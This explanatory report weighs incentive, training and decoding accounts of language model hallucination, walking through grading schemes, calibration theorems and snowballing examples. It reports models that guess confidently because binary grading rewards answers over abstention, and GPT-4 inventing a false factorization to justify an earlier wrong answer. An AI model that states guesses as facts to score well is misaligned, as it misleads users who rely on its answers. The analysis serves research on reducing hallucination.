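# Do the evaluation, training and decoding explanations of language model hallucination compete or fit together?

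## What hallucination is and the three explanations offered for it

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, produce fluent text on almost any subject, but some of it is false. Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this kind a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 on 11 May 2025 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher and the paper's first author. The prompt asked for a day and month only if the model knew them. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. None of the attempts produced "I don't know", although the prompt allowed that answer.

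### Errors about the world and errors about a text

The word "hallucination" has meant several things. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) reports that machine translation researchers first used it for output that reads well in the target language but has lost its connection to the source sentence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) follows the term from there into summarization, where a phrase counted as a hallucination if the source document did not support it, even if the phrase was true. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, many authors came to use the word for a fluent claim that is false.

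The word "hallucination" covers two kinds of error. If a news article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations and a summary says the company exceeded them, the error is about the supplied text. If a model answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won, the error is about the world. An answer can be one kind of error without being the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model that, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might mark that answer as a hallucination, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might mark it as correct.

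The argument over causes mainly concerns errors about the world. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls these errors "fact-conflicting" and suggests that recent research concentrates on them because there is no single authority to check them against and because they do more harm in practice.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts an output as a hallucination only if it disagrees with the model's training data or with the user's input. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked late in 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it names Tokyo. The answer is false, since Paris had held the Games by then, but under this definition it is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. The definition also excludes any falsehood that a model faithfully repeats from its training data. A wider definition is more useful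 for studying causes, so in this report a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states as if it were true, wherever the falsehood came from. Fiction written on request does not count, and neither does a guess that the model presents as a guess.

### Making and using a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (The name DEEPSEEK, for instance, may enter a model as D, EEP, SEE and K.) Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

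p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Nothing below depends on the difference between tokens and words, so "word" will do.

In pretraining, the first stage of making a model, developers collect a very large body of text and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well, one word at a time. They minimize cross-entropy, the average of −log p(x) over the training text x, which is low when the model gives high probability to what people wrote. There is too much text to check carefully. Brunello puts the training data of fairly small open models at roughly 2 to 15 trillion tokens; all of Wikipedia, at about 6.3 billion, would make up some 0.3 percent of the lower figure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), written for general readers, explains that the pretraining text provides examples of fluent language but no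 labels that separate true statements from false ones. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text in the manner of the text it learned from.

Calibration is the usual measure of how trustworthy a base model's probabilities are. A model is well calibrated if, for example, answers to which it assigns a probability of 70 percent are right about 70 percent of the time. A well-calibrated model can still give mostly wrong answers. If a model had no way of learning a person's birthday and spread its probability evenly over all the days of the year, it would be perfectly calibrated about that birthday, but nearly every date drawn from those probabilities would be wrong.

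Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. One part is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a record of which responses people preferred. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, it comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the final line of a calculation with the known result.

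Developers also test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. One benchmark, SimpleQA, has 4,326 factual questions, including one about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. A model can answer such a question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain, which means declining to answer. Most well-known benchmarks use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. Public leaderboards rank models by their total scores, and companies use the same totals to decide which version of a model to keep. An alternative is the open rubric, in which the question includes its own scoring rule. The rule might give 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so that a guess is worthwhile only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

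When a user types a question, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and a separate rule, called decoding, picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word. Sampling draws a word at random in proportion to the probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes the probabilities more even before the draw, and lowering it makes them less even. Suppose a model completing a sentence about Barack Obama's year of birth gives 1961 a probability of 80 percent and 1962 a probability of 20 percent. Greedy decoding always writes 1961, while sampling at temperature 1 writes 1962 one time in five. The probability of writing the wrong year rises to about 33 percent at temperature 2 and falls to about 6 percent at 0.5. At temperature 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. A common variant, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of most probable words whose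 combined probability reaches a threshold such as 90 percent. With any of these rules, the chosen word is added to the text, and the model computes all later probabilities with that word in place.

### The three accounts

Supporters of the incentive account compare language models to students in an exam, who guess because a blank answer earns nothing and a guess sometimes earns a mark. In OpenAI's example, a model that names a date for an unknown birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point under binary grading, while a model that abstains has none. Over thousands of questions, the model that guesses ranks higher. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, add that developers also use these scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so the pressure acts throughout development and not only at the final test. On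 this view, DeepSeek-V3 produced dates because its development had favoured models that produce answers. The proposed remedy is to change the grading so that an error is penalized more heavily than an abstention. The account's best-known defenders are Kalai and co-authors at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. One of them, Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as their 2025 paper, blames post-training that penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as a mistake. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, make a similar complaint about the rewards in reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI, however, evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations.

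Supporters of the training account trace hallucination to the limits of what a model can learn from its training text. A model can learn spelling because the patterns recur millions of times, but a birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not met the date in training, or has met it too seldom to retain it, cannot work it out from other dates. OpenAI compares the task to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled pictures a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no program could learn to read a pet's birthday off its picture. Pretraining nevertheless fits the model to text full of definite dates, so the model produces definite dates of its own. Kalai and colleagues give this argument a mathematical form, which applies even if every sentence in the training data is true. Real data also contains errors and gaps, and Brunello regards the unchecked quality of pretraining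 data as the major source of hallucinations. Supporters expect errors to be concentrated on rare facts, a pattern that *PhantomBench* (2026) describes as well established. Kalai and colleagues defend both this account and the incentive account. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026), Horokh and Rizzo's notes on a lecture by Kalai, uses pretraining to explain why hallucinations arise and evaluation to explain why they persist.

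According to the generation account, a model can have learned the right answer and still write a wrong one because of what happens as it generates the text. Part of the cause may be chance. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, argue that sampling adds randomness at every step, when a single wrong word, such as 1962 for 1961, can make a sentence false. Commitment to earlier words may also contribute. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, describe how GPT-4, an OpenAI model, denied that 9677 is prime and then justified this with the false factorization 13 × 745. Asked separately, the same model rejected 13 as a factor. They attribute the false factorization to the opening "No", which stayed in the text and which a coherent continuation had to justify. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination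 as Trajectory Commitment*, goes further and treats hallucination as an early commitment to a path that is easy to enter and hard to leave, and that the first sampled word can decide. On this account, it is unsurprising that the three attempts at the birthday question disagreed, because each attempt sampled its words separately, and once the model has written "15-", a month fits the text better than "I don't know".

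### Where one account ends and the next begins

Reinforcement learning is hard to assign to either the incentive or the training account, because it is a part of training but its reward is a form of grading. In the usual scheme with verifiable rewards, as Mohamadi and colleagues describe it, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention. Binary benchmarks use the same scoring. A finding that such a reward increased guessing could therefore be accurately described as a fact about training or as a fact about incentives.

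The accounts are easier to separate by what causes an effect than by the stage at which it happens. Effects of grading belong to the incentive account, whether the grade is a reward in post-training or a leaderboard score that a company uses to choose between finished models. Effects of data and of the pretraining objective belong to the training account, and the example answers in fine-tuning count as data. Human preferences are a borderline case because people who favour confident answers are both providing information about language and grading it. Once a reward depends on their choices, those choices count as grading.

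The line between the generation and training explanations is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues suspect that snowballing occurs because training teaches models to continue a text consistently. Theirs is still a claim about generation, because they also argue that the process of writing causes a model to state falsehoods that the same model would otherwise avoid.

Writers on hallucination often take a position on how these explanations relate without arguing for it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists three "complementary explanations", although decoding is not among them, and surveys such as *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describe causes that interact across all the stages. Others write as if one explanation displaced another. Zhang and colleagues contrast snowballing with the common view that hallucinations come from gaps in knowledge. Kalai and colleagues give little weight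 to the fact that models write one word at a time, arguing that it matters no more statistically than the fact that people speak that way too. The evaluation, training and decoding explanations may describe different sides of one phenomenon, or they may make claims that cannot all be true.

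## When two explanations of the same thing compete

Two explanations compete if accepting one requires rejecting the other. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to critics' argument that a language model does not really reason because its developers trained it only to predict the next word. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small exercise in logic, so a model could predict words and reason at the same time. The conflict between explanations of hallucination may also be only apparent. Philosophers and biologists have developed several ways to tell a real conflict from an apparent one.

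### Why this rather than that

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argues in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a why-question is incomplete until its alternatives are clear. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" explains why he did not hand it back, but not why he passed over the other fruit. A contrast question is a why-question that states its alternative, in the form "Why this rather than that?"

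Alan Garfinkel, another philosopher, illustrated the point in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) with an apocryphal story about the bank robber Willy Sutton. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) retells a version in which a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed anyone at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other businesses.

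"Why do language models hallucinate?" is ambiguous in the same way. When DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July as Kalai's birthday, one could ask why the model lacked this fact when it has so many others. The training account answers this best, since birthdays follow no pattern. One could also ask why the model answered rather than abstaining. The incentive account answers this better, because a model that lacks a fact due to a gap in its data could still write "I don't know". Finally, one could ask why a model writes this false answer in this run rather than the right one. The generation account answers this best, provided the model could have produced the right answer. The simplest case is an unlucky draw, such as 1962 for Obama's year of birth when the model gives 1961 a higher probability.

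That proviso matters because a why-question presupposes something, a point van Fraassen takes from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. "Why did the conductor warp during the short circuit?" has an answer only if the conductor did warp then. Likewise, "Why does the model lack this truth?" has an answer only if the model lacks it. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it said no, so ignorance is a poor explanation of its false factorization. Kalai's birthday may be the opposite case. If the true date was no more probable than any other, decoding can explain why the model wrote 3 July on one attempt and 15 June on the next, but there is little for it to explain about why the model missed the true date. Experiments would have to determine how many hallucinations resemble each case.

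An answer must also favour what happened over the alternative. Van Fraassen's example is paresis, a disease that affects some people with untreated syphilis. A man's untreated syphilis explains why he has paresis and his healthy brothers do not. It cannot explain why he has paresis and the other members of his club do not, if they all have untreated syphilis too. "It hallucinates because it only predicts the next word" fails for the same reason, because the model produces true statements the same way. Millière and Buckner (2024) call this mistake the "Re-description Fallacy" in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*. A generation explanation must identify a difference between true and false answers, such as an unlucky draw or a mistaken first word.

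Gijsbers argues that answers to contrast questions are parts of one larger explanation, which nobody could give in full. He discusses an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who saw the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also showing. Lipton's taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out that evening. Similarly, the probabilities a model assigns to words as it writes may explain why it wrote June rather than July, but not why it gave a date at all.

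Van Fraassen is less sure that such answers can be combined. He uses the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson's example of a fatal car crash, which a carriage-builder blames on the brakes and a civic planner blames on the tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner imagines a clear view but takes the bad brakes as given, and the carriage-builder does the reverse. Van Fraassen points out that one cannot vary something and hold it fixed at once, and concludes that in a certain sense the answers cannot be combined. Yet both answers can be true, since either good brakes or a clear view alone might have saved the driver. Similarly, a researcher who blames the data for hallucination usually takes the grading as given, and vice versa, so the two have not yet disagreed.

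### Histories, mechanisms and levels

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought that biologists could have avoided many heated arguments by noticing that they were explaining different things. In 1961 he distinguished proximate causes, the immediate influences on an organism, from ultimate causes, the historical reasons why it has one trait rather than another. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) recounts his main example, bird migration. Shortening days are a proximate cause of a bird's departure, and the advantage that migration gave its ancestors is an ultimate cause.

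Mayr also quoted the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who treated two explanations of a tadpole's legs as rivals. Earlier writers had explained the legs as an adaptation to life on land, but a later experimenter found that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpole makes its legs grow. The experiment showed how the legs grow, but not why tadpoles have that mechanism. Similarly, someone who makes a model hallucinate more by raising the temperature has identified a proximate cause but learned little about how the model came to guess.

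In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, divided questions about behaviour more finely than Mayr, into immediate causation, development in the individual, adaptive function and evolution. Beer (2020) writes in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* that he wanted equal attention for each question and for their integration. His scheme suits language models better than Mayr's, where pretraining is hard to place because it is history but also resembles an individual's development, which Mayr treated as proximate. For Tinbergen, decoding would fall under causation, training data under development, and the points that a guess earns under function. Evolution roughly corresponds to companies keeping the versions of a model that score best.

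Laland and colleagues object that proximate and ultimate causes can be cleanly separated only in simple cases. A peacock's tail evolves because peahens prefer it, and the preference evolves in response to the tails, so peahens' choices are both a proximate mechanism and a source of selection. Reinforcement learning contains a similar loop, because the reward can act only on responses that the model generates. If the model never generates "I don't know" during this stage, a reward for abstention has nothing to reinforce. In that case, the guessing should be attributed to grading and generation together.

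Another objection is that an explanation by origin may be true and still explain almost nothing about a particular output. Grzankowski and colleagues complain that "the model learned to predict the next word from a broad range of text" fits anything a model might write. People apply such explanations after seeing the output, when it can no longer prove them wrong. The same is true of "DeepSeek-V3 wrote 3 July because grading rewards guesses", which would have fitted equally well if the model had written 15 June.

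The best reply is to specify what an explanation by origin explains. Van Fraassen remarks that we can explain why a uranium atom decayed, as an instance of uranium decaying, but not why it decayed at that particular moment. Grading may likewise explain why a model guessed a date without explaining why it guessed 3 July. If supporters state explanations by origin precisely, these explanations can also make predictions that could turn out to be false. Errors should be more common on rare facts than on frequent ones, and a model trained with heavier penalties for errors should abstain more often. The complaint therefore succeeds against vague appeals to training but not against a precise training or incentive account. Both predictions concern rates over many questions, however, and neither account can predict which wrong date a user will see.

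In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), David Marr, who studied vision, separated four "nearly independent" levels for describing a nervous system: what it computes, the algorithms it uses, the mechanisms that carry them out, and the hardware. He later reduced them to three. The problem to be solved largely determines what the system computes, whereas the choice of algorithm also depends on the available mechanisms. Kalai and colleagues' claim that nobody could infer a birthday from other birthdays is about the problem, while Zhang and colleagues' claim that a mistaken "No" leads to further errors is about the algorithm.

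A limit in the problem restricts every procedure. If nothing in the training text bears on a birthday, for example, no decoding rule can recover it. But a model may also learn a date from its training text and still write a different one. An argument about what any learner could achieve can therefore show that some errors are unavoidable, but not that the procedure adds no others. This is a reason to be cautious about Kalai and colleagues' view that writing one word at a time matters little.

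### What would make a difference

If everything depended on which question one chose to ask, anyone could protect an account from criticism by choosing a convenient question. Philip Kitcher and a co-author press a version of this objection against van Fraassen. They argue that his theory allows "anything goes" unless he adds constraints, and that these constraints would commit him to an objective standard of explanation that he does not want. Van Fraassen does accept that context may select only among scientifically relevant factors. For hallucination, a test of relevance that does not depend on anyone's interests would be useful.

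In James Woodward's theory of causation, as Millière and Buckner summarize it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while everything else stays fixed. This relation has a direction. For example, changing the reward in training may change how often a model guesses, but deleting guesses from a finished transcript does not change the reward.

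When the proposed cause is training data or rewards, "everything else stays fixed" cannot include the internal numbers that training adjusts, because data and rewards affect what a model writes only through those numbers. The numbers no longer change once a model is finished, so a new scoring rule on a leaderboard cannot alter its answers unless the test uses an open rubric. Researchers who experiment only on finished models can therefore find causes in decoding or in the wording of a prompt, but not in the training data. This limit of their method is not evidence against the training account. To test data or rewards, researchers have to train models the same way except for one of the two.

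A small calculation shows how all three accounts could be right about a difference. Let g be the fraction of questions on which the model lacks the truth, a the probability that it answers such a question anyway, and s the probability that it writes a falsehood although it has the truth. If every guess is wrong, the fraction of questions that lead to a hallucination is

h = g × a + (1 − g) × s

Suppose that g is 40 percent, a is 90 percent and s is 5 percent. Out of 1,000 questions, the model gives 360 false answers because it lacks the truth and another 30 because of slips in generation, for a total of 390. Better data that halves g would lower the total to 220. Grading that reduces a to 30 percent would lower it to 150, and decoding that prevents every slip would lower it to 360.

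The numbers are invented, and facts do not divide so cleanly into those a real model has and those it lacks. But the formula shows why a large effect of grading is not evidence against an effect of data. The effects also depend on each other. Changing the grading prevents 240 falsehoods with the original data but only 120 with the better data, so it is hard to say what share of hallucinations is due to grading.

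### Three ways to be rivals

One way the accounts can still conflict is by answering the same contrast question differently. For example, a supporter of the incentive account may say that an assistant answers rather than abstains because it received no reward for saying "I don't know", while a supporter of the training account may say that it does so because every question in its fine-tuning examples had an answer. This is the mildest form of conflict, because both causes could contribute. It becomes serious only when one side holds that its own cause is sufficient and the other's is negligible.

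Two explanations conflict more sharply when one implies that changing the other's factor would have no effect. Someone who believes that models err only about facts they never learned must expect that no change in decoding will produce more correct answers, while a supporter of the generation account expects that some change will. In the formula, they disagree about whether s is close to zero. An experiment can settle this if both sides first agree on what to measure. For example, greedy decoding might have made DeepSeek-V3 give the same date on all three attempts, but that would not be an improvement if the date was still wrong.

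Two accounts also compete if one depends on a fact about models that the other rules out. The incentive account, for example, requires that a model have some usable sign of when it is likely to be wrong, so it is incompatible with the claim that models cannot represent their own ignorance. Without such a sign, rewarding abstention could still make a model abstain more often, but the model would be just as likely to withhold a true answer as a false one. The generation account requires that the model had learned the right answer, which conflicts with the view that every error comes from a gap in knowledge.

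The table below shows what each account predicts if its own factor is the main cause of hallucination. It includes correct answers and abstentions as well as falsehoods, because a model that abstained on every question would state no falsehoods, whichever account was right.

| Account | If the data cover more facts | If grading rewards abstention | If decoding changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fewer falsehoods, mainly about the newly covered facts | More abstentions, but no more correct answers | Different wrong answers, but no more correct ones about missing facts |
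| Incentive | Fewer gaps, but as much guessing in those that remain | Far fewer falsehoods with the same data | Different guesses, but few additional abstentions |
| Generation | Little change for facts the model had already learned | Fewer answers, but continued slips in those it gives | More correct answers from the same model |

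## What the mathematical arguments prove and what they assume

Kalai and colleagues give separate proofs for the training account and the incentive account. They released both in a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. The first proof shows that a base model that fits its training text well will make errors about facts it could not have learned. The second shows that a test-taker who wants the highest expected score under binary grading should never abstain. Both proofs are mathematically sound, but how much they explain about real models depends on their assumptions.

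### Writing true statements and recognizing them

The proof about training starts with a finite set of plausible statements, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 1 April". Each statement belongs either to V, the set of valid statements, or to E, the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each set. The training text is a sample from a larger body of text in which each statement has a probability p, and the base model writes each statement with a probability p̂. The error rate, err, is p̂(E), the probability that the model writes an error. Kalai and colleagues assume that p(E) = 0, so the training text contains no falsehoods and bad data cannot explain the errors that the theorem predicts.

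They then compare writing with a task that looks easier, recognizing whether a statement is valid. In this task, which they call "Is-It-Valid", half of the statements come from the training distribution p and half are errors picked at random, with every error equally likely. Any language model can serve as a classifier for the task. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the fraction of statements that the classifier gets wrong. The theorem connects the two tasks:

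err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when falsehoods greatly outnumber truths. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If A is the set of statements that the classifier accepts, δ is |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the gap between how often the model writes statements in A and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The proof treats accepted and rejected statements separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the classification task, so accepted errors add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Suppose instead that the classifier rejects valid statements that make up 30 percent of the training distribution. If δ is small, the model must also place about 30 percent of its own probability on statements that the classifier rejects. But the model gives each rejected statement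 a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| in total. The rest of the 30 percent must be on errors.

For a model that answers questions, the theorem holds with |V| as the largest number of valid answers to any question and |E| as the smallest number of wrong ones. For example, a base model that has learned only what a date looks like may be asked about many people whose birthdays never appeared in the training text. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistakes are the true dates, all of which it rejects, so err_iiv is one half. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 percent, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726 percent.

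Misclassification can also occur because a model is too simple to represent a pattern. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two words before it. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it cannot match "her mind" and "his mind" to the right openings. Kalai and colleagues prove that if the two openings are equally common, such a model errs at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

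"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also attributes letter-counting errors to poor models. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, counts letters reliably. R1 spells out the word before it gives a number. The example therefore also supports the decoding explanation, because the way a model arrives at its answer affects whether the answer is right.

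### Why pretraining tends to make δ small

The theorem holds for every language model, but it guarantees errors only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. Suppose that a model puts 70 percent of its probability on the statements in A, while these make up only 60 percent of the training distribution. One could improve the model by multiplying the probability of every statement in A by the same factor s, slightly below 1, and rescaling all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. Apart from a constant, the cross-entropy of the altered model is

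log(1 + (s − 1) × p̂(A)) − p(A) × log s

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), which is 0.1 here, and its absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, some small change in s would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum.

The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment and that training comes close to a minimum. It also uses the average loss over the whole distribution p, but developers can train only on the text they have. A model that memorized its training text could have a low loss on that text and still have a large δ. For large base models, however, a small δ is plausible. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), from which the later theorem was developed, cautions that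 this test measures calibration over answer options and not over whole statements.

Some models never err, and they illustrate the role of δ in the theorem. Horokh and Rizzo analyze a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. Its error rate is zero although its classifier rejects nearly every valid statement, and the theorem still holds because δ is close to 1. A model that only repeats sentences from its training text also avoids errors. If there are more possible falsehoods than training examples, its δ equals the share of true text missing from its training data.

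A model that makes no errors about unlearnable facts must therefore have a large δ. Kalai and colleagues accept this and conclude that well-aligned models should be poorly calibrated. In his talk on this work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

"Poorly calibrated" is a misleading phrase here. An assistant that abstained on exactly the questions it would otherwise get wrong would have a large δ, because people who write about birthdays usually give a date and the assistant usually would not. But it would need accurate information about its own reliability to choose its abstentions so well. The incentive account depends on models having such information, and the theorem does not rule it out.

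### How decoding enters the theorem

The theorem has no term for decoding, but decoding affects it through the definition of err, the chance that a statement drawn from the model's own probabilities is false. Kalai and colleagues do not state the implications below, which are inferred from that definition. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that sampling at temperature 1 uses the probabilities exactly as the model learned them, and the argument that pretraining makes δ small applies to those learned probabilities. Any other decoding rule produces text with different probabilities, so err, err_iiv and δ all have to be calculated again.

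In the example of people with unseen birthdays, if tiny differences between the probabilities lead greedy decoding to a single date for each person, the model gives that date a probability of 1 and the classifier accepts it. All the model's answers are then accepted dates, but only one in 365 of them is true, so δ is 364/365. The classifier is still wrong half the time. The lower bound on errors therefore drops from 99.725 percent to just below zero and no longer guarantees any errors, although the model still gives the wrong date 364 times out of 365.

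Greedy decoding does help when the model has learned something. In the earlier example of Obama's year of birth, sampling at temperature 1 is wrong one time in five and greedy decoding is never wrong. The theorem gives a bound of zero or less in both cases. Because this is only a lower bound on errors of one kind, it cannot show that slips in generation are rare.

Kalai and Vempala's argument against word-by-word generation as a cause of hallucination is also limited to statistics. Because a document's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, training a model to predict the next word is the same objective as training it to predict whole documents, so the order of writing makes no statistical difference. However, they allow that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, might start sentences they cannot finish truthfully because their computation is limited.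 The proofs don't rule out this explanation, which is close to the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues describe.

### Facts that appear only once

The general theorem becomes a prediction once someone can estimate err_iiv. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate it by counting singletons, which are questions that the training data answers exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. They assume that some questions are asked more often than others and that each has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the other answers. They also assume that the training text sometimes gives the correct answer and sometimes abstains, but never gives a wrong one.

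The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much is missing from the training data. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them were the only members of their species on the list. By a rule that goes back to Alan Turing, about one in five of the next birds should belong to a species not yet on the list. Similarly, if a fifth of the training examples are facts that appear once, about a fifth of future examples should involve facts that were not in the training data.

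For those facts, the classifier can do no better than chance. The training data contains no information about an unseen birthday, so nothing changes if one imagines that somebody picks the true date at random after training has finished. Whichever dates the classifier accepts, it will then be wrong half the time on average. Doubling this in the general theorem turns the share of unseen facts into a lower bound on errors. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

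err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose the singleton rate is 20 percent and each question has 364 wrong answers. The term 2/|E| is about 0.005. With a million training examples, the next term, which allows for an unlucky sample, is about 0.118, so the bound is 0.08 − δ. With a hundred million examples, that term falls to about 0.015 and the bound rises to 0.18 − δ. With a hundred thousand examples, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The often-repeated claim that a base model hallucinates at least as often as the singleton rate is therefore an approximation for very large datasets and small δ.

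Kalai and colleagues also show that one cannot prove a much higher rate. They describe a perfectly calibrated model that memorizes every answer in its training data and picks at random among the possible answers to other questions. In the case with a hundred million examples, this model errs at most about 20 percent of the time. It is right about every singleton and errs only on facts that never appeared in training. Singletons therefore indicate that other facts are missing from the training data, but a model need not hallucinate about the singletons themselves.

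This model abstains only as often as people do in the training distribution. If writers who mention a certain person's birthday decline to give it in a tenth of cases, the model declines equally often, whether or not the date appeared in its training data. Adding more statements of ignorance to the training text would therefore make a calibrated model abstain more, but not specifically where it lacks the answer. On the training account, then, a base model answers rather than abstains because it imitates writers who usually knew what they were writing about, and this explanation does not depend on grading.

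The 2024 paper by Kalai and Vempala reached a similar bound without questions or abstentions. Their example is a post reporting that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. With a probability of at least 99 percent, they find that

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where the monofact rate is an earlier name for the singleton rate, n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration is stricter than δ because it compares probabilities at every level and not at one threshold. They assume that each document contains at most one fact and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If half of all lunch reports appear exactly once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports. The bound needs falsehoods to outnumber truths enormously, as they do for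 lunches. For birthdays, with 364 falsehoods to each truth, the third term alone is 0.82 and the bound is useless. The newer theorem replaces this term with 2/364.

Neither bound covers invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so an article's title usually appears in many places, and few titles are singletons. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason why models must invent references. They suggest that a model may have too little capacity to store all the titles, and Kalai and colleagues similarly blame poor models. Both are training explanations, but the singleton theorem does not support them.

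*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) shows that bad calibration alone does not prevent hallucination, even though both bounds subtract miscalibration. The paper defines innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. A model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, under two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions: that truths are rare and that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. More data does not help as long as the model keeps innovating. This fits the example of greedy decoding, where the model became badly calibrated but still wrote dates it had never seen. The result does not cover things that a model can work out, such as a sum that never appeared in its training text.

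### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) bases its proof on the limits of what any computer program can do, rather than on statistics. It defines a world by a function f that gives the one correct output for every input. A model hallucinates if, however much training it receives, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

Their proof uses diagonalization, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in a class as h₀, h₁, h₂ and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂, and so on. They then choose f so that the correct output for s₀ differs from h₀'s, the correct output for s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input. If the correct output for each input sₙ differs from the outputs of all the models from h₀ to hₙ, every model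 is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which repeats the argument, notes that it assumes a truth that can be defined outside the list of models. Xu and colleagues choose this truth after the models, to make the models wrong. They prove that every model errs about some possible world, but not that it must err about facts in the actual world, such as birthdays or chemistry. Their claim that hallucination is inevitable for real models therefore goes further than the proof.

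"Hallucination is Inevitable" identifies real tasks that are too hard for current models, such as listing every string of length n that uses only two letters. For n = 40, there are more than a trillion such strings. But the paper acknowledges that its theory does not account for errors on problems within a model's computational abilities. Looking up a birthday requires hardly any computation, so the theory cannot explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave the wrong birthday for Adam Kalai.

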